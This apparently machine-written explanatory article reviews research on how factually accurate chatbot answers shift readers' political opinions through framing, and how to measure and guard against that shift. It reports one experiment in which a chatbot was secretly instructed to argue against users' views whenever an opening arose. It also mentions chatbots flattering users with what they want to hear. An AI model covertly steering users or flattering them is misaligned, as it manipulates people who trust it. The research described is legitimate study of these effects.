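# Safeguards against unintended opinion shift from accurate chatbot answers

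## How accurate answers shift opinions

Chatbots answer questions in ordinary language using large language models, which produce text from patterns learned from enormous collections of writing. People use chatbots to look up history, health advice and the details of policies. An answer can contain no false statements and still leave readers, on average, with a different opinion than another accurate text would have. Researchers measure this opinion shift as the difference in average opinion between people who read the answer and comparable people who read another text or nothing. Proposed safeguards include labels and warnings, source citations, answers that present several framings, rules on balance, audits, and disclosure of how companies steer their models.

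Two accurate chatbot answers about the same event might lead readers to different opinions, depending on what each answer emphasizes. For example, some 65,000 Seattle workers stopped work from 6 to 11 February 1919 in the first general strike in the United States, which failed. One answer might open with tens of thousands of people from many unions acting in solidarity, a national first. Another might open with a failed strike that brought the city to a halt for five days. Readers who had never heard of the strike might well differ afterward on whether strikes are an appropriate way to pursue a grievance, depending on which answer they read. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this question that used the Seattle strike as one of its two events.

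### How true sentences persuade

Framing is the selection, emphasis, order and wording of true statements that make one reading of an issue more salient. Selection is unavoidable because a few hundred words on a strike of 65,000 people must leave out nearly all of it. A reader who looks no further won't learn what the answer omits, such as the workers' grievances or the disruption to everyone else in the city. An answer can also emphasise one fact by giving it a paragraph while mentioning another only in a subordinate clause. Order matters because people tend to give extra weight to what they read first, which psychologists call the primacy effect. Wording matters too, since most events have several accurate names. "Walkout", "work stoppage" and "shutdown" can all describe the same five-day strike. A fact-checker checking each sentence of such an answer will find no errors, because the slant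 comes from how the sentences were chosen and arranged.

Language models make these choices whenever they condense a text, even when nobody asks for a slant. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. They then used another model to classify each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases on average. To test for primacy, or favouring the start of a text, they split each source into thirds and measured how closely the summary matched each one. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was closer to the opening than to the middle by more than a set margin.

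Changes in tone do not necessarily add up to a slant. In the news interviews, tone shifted both from neutral to negative and from negative to neutral, so some changes would cancel out over many summaries. Flips between positive and negative made up less than 1%. The product reviews showed a more consistent pattern, with positive to neutral the most common change. Alessa and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that such changes affect readers, and the models they used, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, were small or old by 2025 standards.

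*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that framing alone can shift opinions. The experiment used three chatbots built on the same 2024 model and given the same accurate budget facts. One framed the facts to favour lower defence spending, for instance by stressing the education and healthcare that the money could pay for. Another favoured higher spending, and the third stayed neutral. Participants rated their preferred level of defence spending on an eight-point scale, exchanged at least six messages with one of the chatbots, and then rated their preference again. Those who talked with a slanted chatbot moved in its direction relative to those who talked with the neutral one.

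About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, often by hardening their original views. These proportions deserve some caution because Wise and colleagues recruited 514 people and kept only 336 after dropouts and incomplete conversations. But when a framing persuades some readers and repels others, fairly large individual shifts can average out to a small one, and nearly all of this research reports averages.

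### Latent and prompted bias

Wise and colleagues instructed their chatbots to lean a particular way. The slant that results from such an instruction is called prompted bias. Latent bias is a slant in a model's default answers that no user asked for. It comes from the training data or from the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. An early study, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), points to both origins. In simulated votes in a US presidential election, the 18 models tested preferred the Democratic nominee. The preference was stronger in models that had gone through instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests.

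Latent bias can lean different ways on different subjects. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models the same bills, court cases and survey questions that American legislators, judges and voters had responded to. Most models looked moderate overall, but a single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another. An overall score showing that a chatbot "leans left" is therefore a poor guide to its answer on a particular question.

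The distinction between latent and prompted bias is less clear when the developer writes the instruction. In July 2025, xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok to permit "politically incorrect" claims, and Grok then produced racist and antisemitic posts. xAI had written the instruction, but for users asking ordinary questions, it applied by default.

Prompted bias and latent bias both differ from falsehood, which a reader can try to check against a source. They also differ from deliberate persuasion, in which someone sets up a chatbot to argue throughout a conversation in order to change a user's mind. Prompted bias can serve that purpose, but it can also be innocent. For example, a student who asks for a conservative account of the Seattle strike knows they have requested a slant. With latent bias, the reader has no false claim to catch and has made no request that would put them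 on guard.

### The history experiment

Shu and colleagues recruited 1,912 people in the United States, a sample that matched the population on several social and demographic characteristics, and randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of two short historical texts. One text covered the Seattle strike. The other covered the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups that protested in 1968 to demand courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. Their protests led to the first ethnic studies departments.

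*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers, covers the same events and describes how they made the same four kinds of text. For the first version, they lightly edited the Wikipedia articles to match the length of the others. For the default version, they asked GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, for a plain summary, with a standing instruction to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they replaced that instruction with a list of questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American opinion survey, each with a liberal or a conservative answer attached, and then asked for the summary. All the AI texts were factually accurate.

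After each text, participants gave their opinions on related current issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools and universities should use curricula to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them over the two events.

| Version read | Mean opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
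|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread. It lets readers compare studies that use different scales. A d of 0.14 is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average reader of the default summary would be at about the 56th percentile of Wikipedia readers. Still, the default text shifted opinions roughly half as much as text the researchers had explicitly requested with a liberal slant, even though they requested no slant for the default.

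When readers were grouped by their own politics, the liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative version had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives, who moved 0.17 points. The default version had no detectable effect in any group. Splitting the sample makes estimates noisier, so a weak effect could be missed. But Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for no effect against the evidence for some effect, and it moderately favoured no effect in each group. This is hard to reconcile with the default version's overall shift of 0.10 points, because with random assignment the overall shift should be roughly the average of the shifts within the groups. Either each group moved by an amount too small to detect or chance inflated the overall figure. The evidence that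 latent bias in the default version moved readers is therefore weaker than the evidence that the liberal framing did.

The choice of two deliberately obscure events also limits the finding. The sociologist Daniel Karell, one of the four researchers, said in an interview for *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that he had half expected to find nothing. He thought that events on which people already hold firm views, such as the September 11 attacks, would probably have produced no shift. A separate check of GPT-4o's output found liberal framing in its default summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, and the framing persisted under a simpler instruction. However, the check did not measure whether those summaries shifted readers' opinions, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Wikipedia served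 as the baseline, but Karell and colleagues write that they regard no source as unbiased, so the 0.10 difference between the two texts cannot show which of them is slanted.

Aldahoul and colleagues found no persuasive effect when voters discussed a policy issue with a model that had not been instructed to argue one side. Their estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect they had registered in advance as meaningful. When they did instruct the model to argue one side, attitudes moved by more than 10 percentage points relative to conversations without that instruction. Differences in design may explain why Shu and colleagues did find an effect from default answers. They gave people a finished text about something unfamiliar, whereas voters discussing public policy with a model can push back, ask for the other side, and draw on views they already hold. Together, the experiments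 suggest that default answers shift opinion only under some conditions, most plausibly when the subject is new to the reader.

### Summaries above search results

Many people now read AI text without opening a chatbot, in the summaries that search engines place among their results. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, built mock results pages on four disputed health topics: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. The researchers then told GPT-4o to summarise those results in 100 words, emphasising only benefits or only harms. The 2,004 American participants saw a page with one of these summaries or the same page without one.

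For example, the benefit-framed summary for the query "what should i know about raw milk?" listed help with digesting lactose, protection against childhood allergies, support for the immune system, and nutrients that pasteurisation would reduce. It left out the harms, which the results below it also covered.

Benefit-framed summaries raised average attitudes by 0.38 points (d = 0.25) compared with the page that had no summary, and harm-framed ones lowered them by 0.40 (d = 0.27), on a six-point scale from harmful to beneficial and from foolish to wise. Support for policy, such as restrictions on the sale of raw milk, moved less. Harm-framed summaries shifted it by d = 0.23 in the direction of their framing, while the effect of benefit-framed summaries (d = 0.04) was indistinguishable from zero. Intentions to consume the product followed the same pattern, with a shift of d = 0.21 for harm-framed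 summaries and a non-significant 0.09 for benefit-framed ones.

The summaries contained only information from the search results, so Xu and colleagues came close to isolating the effects of selection and emphasis. Participants also spent about the same time on the page whether or not it had a summary. However, the experiment was not a clean test of accurate default answers. The summaries were prompted to be slanted and may have been more one-sided than a search engine's own. Some of the material was also wrong. Although the researchers drew claims from sources such as US health agencies, they had to correct factual errors with some participants at the end. Participants also saw a static page with invented web addresses and could not click through to anything.

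Benefit-framed summaries moved attitudes more among people who said they knew little about the topic, while the effect of harm-framed summaries on attitudes did not depend on familiarity. Participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, which may have affected their ratings. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order of preference. One-sided information from an AI search tool strongly affected attitudes to the voting system, and earlier exposure to the subject protected people against this effect. Together with Karell's remark about September 11, these findings make prior knowledge the best-supported guess about what separates people whose attitudes shift from those whose attitudes don't.

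Trust in AI is a less reliable predictor of whose opinions shift. In Xu and colleagues' data, people who trusted AI more moved further on several measures. In the ranked-choice experiment, prior trust in AI made people less susceptible to the slanted information. The two studies may have measured different kinds of trust, since a related belief in the second study, that machines are objective, did make people more susceptible. Because the results conflict, it would be unwise to design a safeguard on the assumption that lowering trust in AI reduces the shift.

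### Small effects and repeated use

Even a shift of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale can matter when it comes from a chatbot, because chatbots reach far more people than a single pamphlet does. Karell and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of more than 500 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. Newspapers with opposite leanings can offset one another across a population, but a widely used model gives similar answers to many people who ask the same question, so if its framing favors one side, the small shifts add up. Switching to another chatbot may not help much. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had people discuss policy proposals with models from six companies and found no significant overall difference between the models in how they changed people's views.

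Political questions make up a small share of chatbot use, which limits the opportunities for such shifts. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% of the conversations involved elections or voting, and about 5.75% involved politics, public policy or social issues. But a much larger share of people may ask about politics occasionally. A British survey in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that 32% of chatbot users had used one to research politics or current affairs before the 2024 general election. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will continue to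 consume little political news, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult even with AI. That argument is weaker for history or health than for news and elections, because people seldom think of their questions about history or health as political.

In Yale University's press release *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell called the effects "modest" and said they could compound with frequent use. He told Dolan that this would need further research.

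The closest test so far comes from Velez and colleagues, although they studied deliberate persuasion. They built a chatbot platform and let 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group had a version with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Others kept the unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income. The covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation.

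Weekly surveys did not clearly show that the covert effect grew. This was partly because exposure was low. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But low exposure cannot fully explain the result, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, yet their opinions shifted no further.

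Velez and colleagues also provide one of the few measurements of how long a shift lasts. In the weeks before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favourably or to weigh its pros and cons. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 (about 60%) remained three weeks later. In the main experiment, the covert effect looked larger among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey (0.099) than among those who had one within a week (0.059). This would fit a fading effect, but the researchers warn against interpreting the difference causally because participants' own behaviour determined which group they were in.

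These results suggest that opinion shifts are unlikely to accumulate rapidly on a single issue. They are weaker evidence about latent bias, which can enter through whatever the user asks and can affect answers on many subjects related to the same general outlook. A person who asks about a strike one week and a student protest the next might be nudged in the same direction twice without ever discussing a policy. Karell's conjecture was about default answers of this sort, which the eight-week experiment did not test.

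### Learning and slant

One objection to treating these opinion shifts as a problem is that informative writing is supposed to change minds. Someone who learns how a tax works may come to oppose it, and a text that changed no reader's opinion probably taught them nothing important. If an accurate answer shifts people's opinions because they now know more, a safeguard against the shift would also prevent learning.

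Some of the evidence supports the objection. The same British study found that conversations with chatbots raised political knowledge as much as people's own internet searches did. Karell and colleagues found that readers of GPT-4o's default summaries answered more factual recall questions correctly than readers of Wikipedia (d = 0.48). Measured in standard deviations, that difference is more than three times the size of the shift in opinion.

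Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries both recalled more than readers of Wikipedia, but their opinions moved in opposite directions, and the two groups' averages ended up 0.31 points apart on the five-point scale. Knowledge of the facts that both summaries contained cannot explain that gap. Some of it may come from learning different facts, if each summary included true details that the other left out, and the rest comes from emphasis and wording. An accurate answer can therefore inform readers and slant their opinions at the same time, so a rise in knowledge does not show that a text is free of slant. In practice, a shift is driven by slant rather than learning if opinions depend on which of several accurate and comparably informative texts people read.

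Hewitt and colleagues tried to set a measurable standard for good influence, using four deliberative polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. The polls covered 65 proposals on subjects from voting rules to energy. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans either discuss these proposals with a chatbot that had no instruction to persuade or, as a control, talk with it about travel. About 44% of those who discussed a proposal said the conversation had changed their views.

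Across the proposals, the average opinion changes after the chatbot conversations correlated with those in the deliberative polls, while the changes in the control group did not. This is the best evidence that much of an unprompted chatbot's effect on opinion resembles the effect of people informing themselves and thinking, although different processes could move opinions in similar directions.

One clear difference was that deliberation had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together on these proposals, by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, and talking with a chatbot did not. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, while people with opposing views in the same room do not, but they could not confirm this with their data. They also concede that experts have to choose what goes into a deliberative poll's briefing materials. A standard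 meant to separate learning from slant therefore still depends on someone's choice of which true statements to include.

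## Measuring opinion shift in readers

Researchers test whether an answer shifts opinion by running a reader trial, a randomised experiment in which people read different texts and then report their opinions. They compare group averages because nobody can observe what one person would have thought after reading something else. Testing a safeguard requires at least one more group, which reads the same answer with the safeguard added.

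### Running a reader trial

A company may want to know whether its chatbot's answers about labour history shift opinions on strikes. Testing a random sample of the questions users ask will show how large the typical shift is. Testing questions that staff already suspect of drawing slanted answers is more likely to reveal a shift, but will exaggerate how common shifts are. Because chatbots word their answers differently each time, the company should also collect several answers to each question, so that the results don't depend on the wording of a single answer.

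The company then needs a baseline text of about the same length and difficulty as the answer, so that it can measure the answer's effect by comparison. A computer assigns each participant to a text at random, so the groups differ only by chance in their politics, age and prior knowledge. Dropouts can make the groups unbalanced again. If conservatives abandon a liberal-sounding text more often than a neutral one, the people who remain will look more liberal even if the text changed nobody's mind.

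After reading, participants answer opinion questions that the researchers fixed in advance. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked people to rate their agreement with a policy on a five-point scale, then calculated the share who agreed at all. A share is easy to understand, but it doesn't change when someone moves from strong to mild opposition.

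Chen and colleagues also used data collected before the treatment to make their estimates more precise. The most useful data is usually the person's earlier opinion on the same issue. If earlier and later opinions correlate at r, adjusting for the earlier one reduces the number of readers needed by r², or about half when r is 0.7. But asking about strikes just before showing a text about a strike may reveal the study's purpose or make people stick to their first answer. Asking some days earlier lowers that risk.

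Chen et al. and Shu et al. both measured opinions immediately after the treatment. A follow-up survey some weeks later would show whether the shift lasts.

A trial that covers many topics will also produce false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, 20 tests of texts with no effect will yield one significant result on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses more real shifts. Shu and colleagues used the milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. It ranks the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m. That result and every one ranked before it count as significant.

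### The baseline problem

Researchers can measure an opinion shift only by comparing it with something else. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) make the same point about Wikipedia's neutrality in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, since researchers can judge that neutrality only against another account of the subject. Most of the team work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia.

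Wikipedia is a sensible baseline for measuring what changes when people ask a chatbot instead of looking something up. It is less suitable as a neutral reference point for measuring slant. Johnson and colleagues explain that, under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors are supposed to represent views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, not to find a middle ground. When those sources mostly favour one side, an article that follows the policy will too.

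Several studies suggest that Wikipedia leans modestly liberal on politics. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared its articles on US politics with matching articles in Encyclopædia Britannica and found Wikipedia's more slanted toward Democratic viewpoints. Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, measured sentiment around 1,628 political terms and found that Wikipedia has a mild to moderate tendency to describe right-of-centre figures more negatively. An analysis described by Dolan (2025) found a moderate liberal lean in the news outlets that Wikipedia cites, even after allowing for their reliability.

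Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models rate articles on 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. For Wikipedia, 29.7% of the ratings indicated some bias, and politicians from parties with liberal positions on LGBT rights and immigration received slightly more favourable treatment. But ideology and the choice of rating model together explained only about 6% of the variation in the Wikipedia ratings. The 29.7% figure also depends heavily on which models did the rating, since across both encyclopedias Claude rated 25% of articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%.

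If the Wikipedia texts on the Seattle strike and the student protests lean the same way as the politicians' biographies, GPT-4o's default summaries are further from neutral than the 0.10 points that Shu and colleagues measured. But the biographies are weak evidence about texts on two obscure protests.

Whether a chatbot's answer seems to lean left or right can depend on which encyclopedia it is compared with. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) used a classifier to score how strongly each sentence in a biography suggested a conservative rather than a liberal author. In February 2026, 89% of Republican politicians' biographies scored further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. The biography of Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, scored 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, so a chatbot's account of him that scored 0.12 would lean right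 compared with Wikipedia and left compared with Grokipedia. Democrats' biographies scored about the same on both encyclopedias on average. Koch and Posztos measured texts rather than readers, and they warn that their classifier cannot tell an author who takes sides from one who describes a politician's positions.

An expert baseline, such as a summary commissioned from a historian, has more authority on which facts matter, but two historians might select different facts. If Greenstein and Zhu's result carried over from politics to history, an expert baseline would be to the right of Wikipedia, and GPT-4o's default summaries would look more liberal than they did in the experiment.

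Comparing readers with people who read nothing on the subject measures the answer's whole effect, including what people learn from it. All four of Shu and colleagues' groups read about the events, so their averages of 3.57 for the default text and 3.47 for Wikipedia don't show how far either text moved opinion. If people who had read nothing would have averaged 3.57, the default text didn't change opinion and Wikipedia made readers more conservative. If they would have averaged 3.47, Wikipedia had no effect and the default text made readers more liberal. If they would have averaged 3.37, both texts made readers more liberal, the default text by twice as much. Chen and colleagues showed many people in their comparison group an unrelated video, which keeps the groups' experiences more similar than showing them nothing would.

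A fourth possible baseline is the midpoint between two deliberately slanted texts. Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries averaged 3.67 and 3.36, so the midpoint is 3.515. Relative to that midpoint, the default text leans liberal by 0.055 points and Wikipedia leans conservative by 0.045. With about 478 readers in each group, the margin of error for the default text's lean is roughly ±0.08. The default text's liberal shift is therefore significant when measured against Wikipedia but not against the midpoint. But the midpoint is neutral only if both slanted texts shift readers equally far. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have worked against the model's own tendencies. If that weakened the conservative text, the midpoint would be too liberal and would understate the default text's slant.

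A trial can include several baselines, and a finding that holds against all of them is much more convincing. Tests of safeguards partly avoid the problem of choosing a baseline because they compare the same answer with and without the safeguard, but whether the change is an improvement still depends on the baseline. A safeguard that lowered the average from 3.57 to 3.52 would bring readers closer to both the Wikipedia baseline and the midpoint. But if people who read nothing averaged 3.60, it would also move readers further from what they would have thought on their own.

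### How many readers a trial needs

When d = 0.14, a random reader of the AI text scores higher than a random reader of the baseline text about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Detecting so slight a difference takes many people. The usual formula for the number of readers in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists. Because d is squared, halving d quadruples the number of readers needed.

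| Aim of the trial | Difference (d) | Readers per group | Total readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the default text's shift | 0.14 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Detect that a safeguard halves the shift | 0.07 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| The same, with the safeguard also tested on the baseline text | 0.07 | 6,400 | 25,600 |
| Show that two texts are equivalent | within 0.05 | 6,900 | 13,700 |

The third row covers safeguards that might influence opinion by themselves. A notice that mentions conservative criticism of unions could lower support for strikes whichever text it accompanied. It would appear to halve a liberal shift, but would also push readers of a neutral text to the right. To rule this out, researchers need four groups to compare the gap between the two texts with and without the notice. They should also test what readers learned, since a notice could reduce the shift by leading people to skip the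 answer.

The last row is for a company that wants to show its answer has no meaningful effect. The company can use an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference lies within a margin chosen in advance. Failing to detect a shift is not enough, because a small trial could easily miss one. For a margin of 0.05 and two texts with identical effects, the formula becomes 2(1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05².

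By these standards, Shu and colleagues' experiment was somewhat small. With about 478 readers per group, it had roughly a 58% chance of detecting a true shift of d = 0.14. Significant results from trials this small tend to overestimate the effect, because underestimates often miss significance. A safeguard trial planned around 0.14 might therefore recruit too few people. Follow-ups need even more people. If a shift of 0.14 faded to about 60% of its size in three weeks, like the shift Velez and colleagues tracked, detecting the remainder would take about 2,200 readers per group, before allowing for dropouts.

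A product that answers questions on everything would need testing on many topics. Testing whether a safeguard halves the shift on each of 50 topics would take 320,000 readings, or 1.28 million a year if the company updated its model four times a year. A Bonferroni correction for 50 tests would raise these numbers further. Having each participant read about several topics reduces the number of people to recruit, but a full trial of every topic after every update is still unrealistic.

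A cheaper approach is to assign a few readers to each of a random sample of topics and estimate the average shift, much as Hewitt and colleagues did with their policy proposals. But a liberal shift on one topic can cancel out a conservative shift on another in that average. Companies could keep the large trials for widely read topics and for those where the answers appear slanted when scored without readers.

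### What size of shift would justify action

A large enough trial will detect even a trivial shift, so statistical significance cannot be the criterion for action. A company could instead register in advance the smallest shift it would treat as meaningful, as Aldahoul and colleagues did. It would act if the whole confidence interval lay above that threshold, leave the answer alone if the whole interval lay below it, and otherwise recruit more readers. Shu and colleagues' estimate of 0.14 has an interval from about 0.01 to 0.27, so a company with a threshold of 0.05 would need more readers to decide.

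Opinion shift can be compared with the effect of political advertising. In Chen and colleagues' trial, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points. Chatbots told to argue for the policy raised it by 20.3 points. If half of a baseline group supports a policy and opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of d = 0.14 raises support to about 55.6%, which is less than half the effect of the immigration video. But Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of an advertisement against a higher minimum wage at only 5.9 points, about the same as the default summaries. The strictness of a rule that accurate answers must move people less than an advertisement does would therefore depend heavily on which advertisement the company chose.

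The variation among good human texts may be a better guide to setting the threshold. If summaries by several competent historians left readers' opinions 0.10 points apart, requiring a chatbot to stay within 0.05 points of one of them would be unreasonable. The threshold should also depend on how many people read the answer and how much the safeguard worsens it for them. A small shift could justify rewording a widely read answer, but not making it much less informative.

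### Simulated readers

Researchers can use language models to simulate readers, which costs much less than recruiting people. A researcher describes a person to the model, including traits such as age, education and politics, shows it a text, and asks how that person would respond. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, describes the most favourable evidence, a 2026 study in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. GPT-4's predictions for 70 American experiments correlated strongly with the real results, but the predicted effects were about twice the true size. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in all three experiments on individuals and in five of six comparisons between groups. Zhu and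 colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people.

An exaggerated effect does little harm when a company only wants to rank five possible safeguards, but it matters much more when the company has to decide whether a shift is below a threshold. False alarms make that decision harder still. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a large replication project in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Testing safeguards poses a further difficulty because it means measuring whether a notice changes the effect of a text, which statisticians call an interaction. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects in the same project but only 47% of interactions.

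*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) came closest to simulating a reader trial. The researchers asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each person. Even when given the person's real starting opinion, the models changed opinions more often than people did, but in smaller steps, and generally put too many people in the neutral middle. Without it, the simulations failed altogether. Newer models did not always do better. These errors differ from the doubled effects in the *Nature* study, so halving every simulated effect would not be a reliable fix.

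Realistic answers don't guarantee accurate estimates of effects either. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries in an experiment on 11 climate interventions. Three models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions, but their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. Current models may estimate opinion shifts better, because the models tested were small and old, and their largest errors were about what people did rather than what they believed. Still, a company should check simulated readers against the shifts measured in real trials, not against how lifelike their answers seem.

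Hullman and colleagues favour combining simulated and human readers. Researchers simulate everyone in a human trial, plus a much larger number of other readers. They average the simulated answers, then correct that average by the average gap between real and simulated answers in the human trial. The correction removes the model's bias, so poor predictions waste effort without distorting the result. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to randomised trials.

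How much simulated answers reduce the number of people a trial needs depends on how well the model predicts individual answers. With unlimited simulations and the best weighting, a correlation of r between simulated and real answers reduces the human sample by a fraction r². At r = 0.3, a safeguard trial would need about 2,900 people per group instead of 3,200. If the trial already adjusts for each person's earlier opinion, simulation reduces the sample further only to the extent that it improves on predictions from that opinion alone.

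## Labels and warnings

Labels and warnings leave a chatbot's answer unchanged and rely on people to read it differently. An authorship label identifies the text as written by AI but does not indicate its slant. A general warning adds that AI answers may be biased or one-sided. A directional warning names the side the source supposedly favours.

With each type of notice, readers still have to correct for slant themselves. Suppose someone reads GPT-4o's default summary of the Seattle strike and wants to reach the opinion she would have formed from Wikipedia. With only an authorship label, she has to know already that the model tends to frame strikes in a liberal way. A general warning gives her a reason to look for slant, but she has to identify its direction in an account of an unfamiliar event. A directional warning gives her the direction but not the size. Readers of the default summary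 averaged 0.10 points more liberal than readers of Wikipedia, so if she corrected by 0.30 points, she would end up twice as far from Wikipedia's readers as if she had ignored the notice. Notices also don't supply the facts that the summary left out.

### Authorship labels

People who learn that AI wrote a text don't seem to discount its arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write persuasive messages about four policies on which few people hold firm views, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They corrected any factual errors, then told some of their 1,601 American participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

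The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Support moved 0.11 points further with the AI label than without a label, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.73 points less persuasion to 1.96 points more, so the label probably didn't remove even a fifth of the shift.

Disbelief in the label can't explain this result, since 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. Without the label, most of them probably wouldn't have guessed that AI wrote the message, because only 31% of the people who saw no label thought so. Chatbot users already know they are dealing with AI, so they would learn even less from an authorship label. Of the characteristics Gallegos and colleagues examined, only age made a difference. Older participants reacted less favourably to a message with the AI label than to one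 with the human label.

Calling the model an "expert" may have lent the messages some authority. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested a plainer label. A nationally representative sample of 3,861 British adults saw an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence naming ChatGPT as the author. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy differed by only 0.022 points on a five-point scale, which could easily be due to chance.

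Some participants read only about the benefits of a basic income, while others read about both benefits and costs. The label lowered perceived accuracy by similar amounts for both texts, so it did not make readers especially wary of the one-sided one. However, Wang and colleagues had no group that read nothing about basic income, so their result doesn't show how large a shift in opinion the label failed to reduce.

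The historical summaries in Karell and colleagues' experiment more closely resemble ordinary chatbot answers. Within each of four groups, the researchers told a random half of the readers whether AI or people had written the texts. But they report only how many factual questions readers answered correctly, not readers' opinions on strikes or curricula. Readers of the AI summaries recalled about as much with the label as without it, so the label at least did not hinder learning.

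Shu and colleagues' opinion experiment used the same kinds of text and also had 1,912 participants, so the two papers may describe the same people. If so, the researchers could check whether the label changed opinions. But dividing 1,912 people by both text and label leaves about 239 in each group, and detecting that a label halves a shift of d = 0.14 would require thousands per group.

### What the EU AI Act requires

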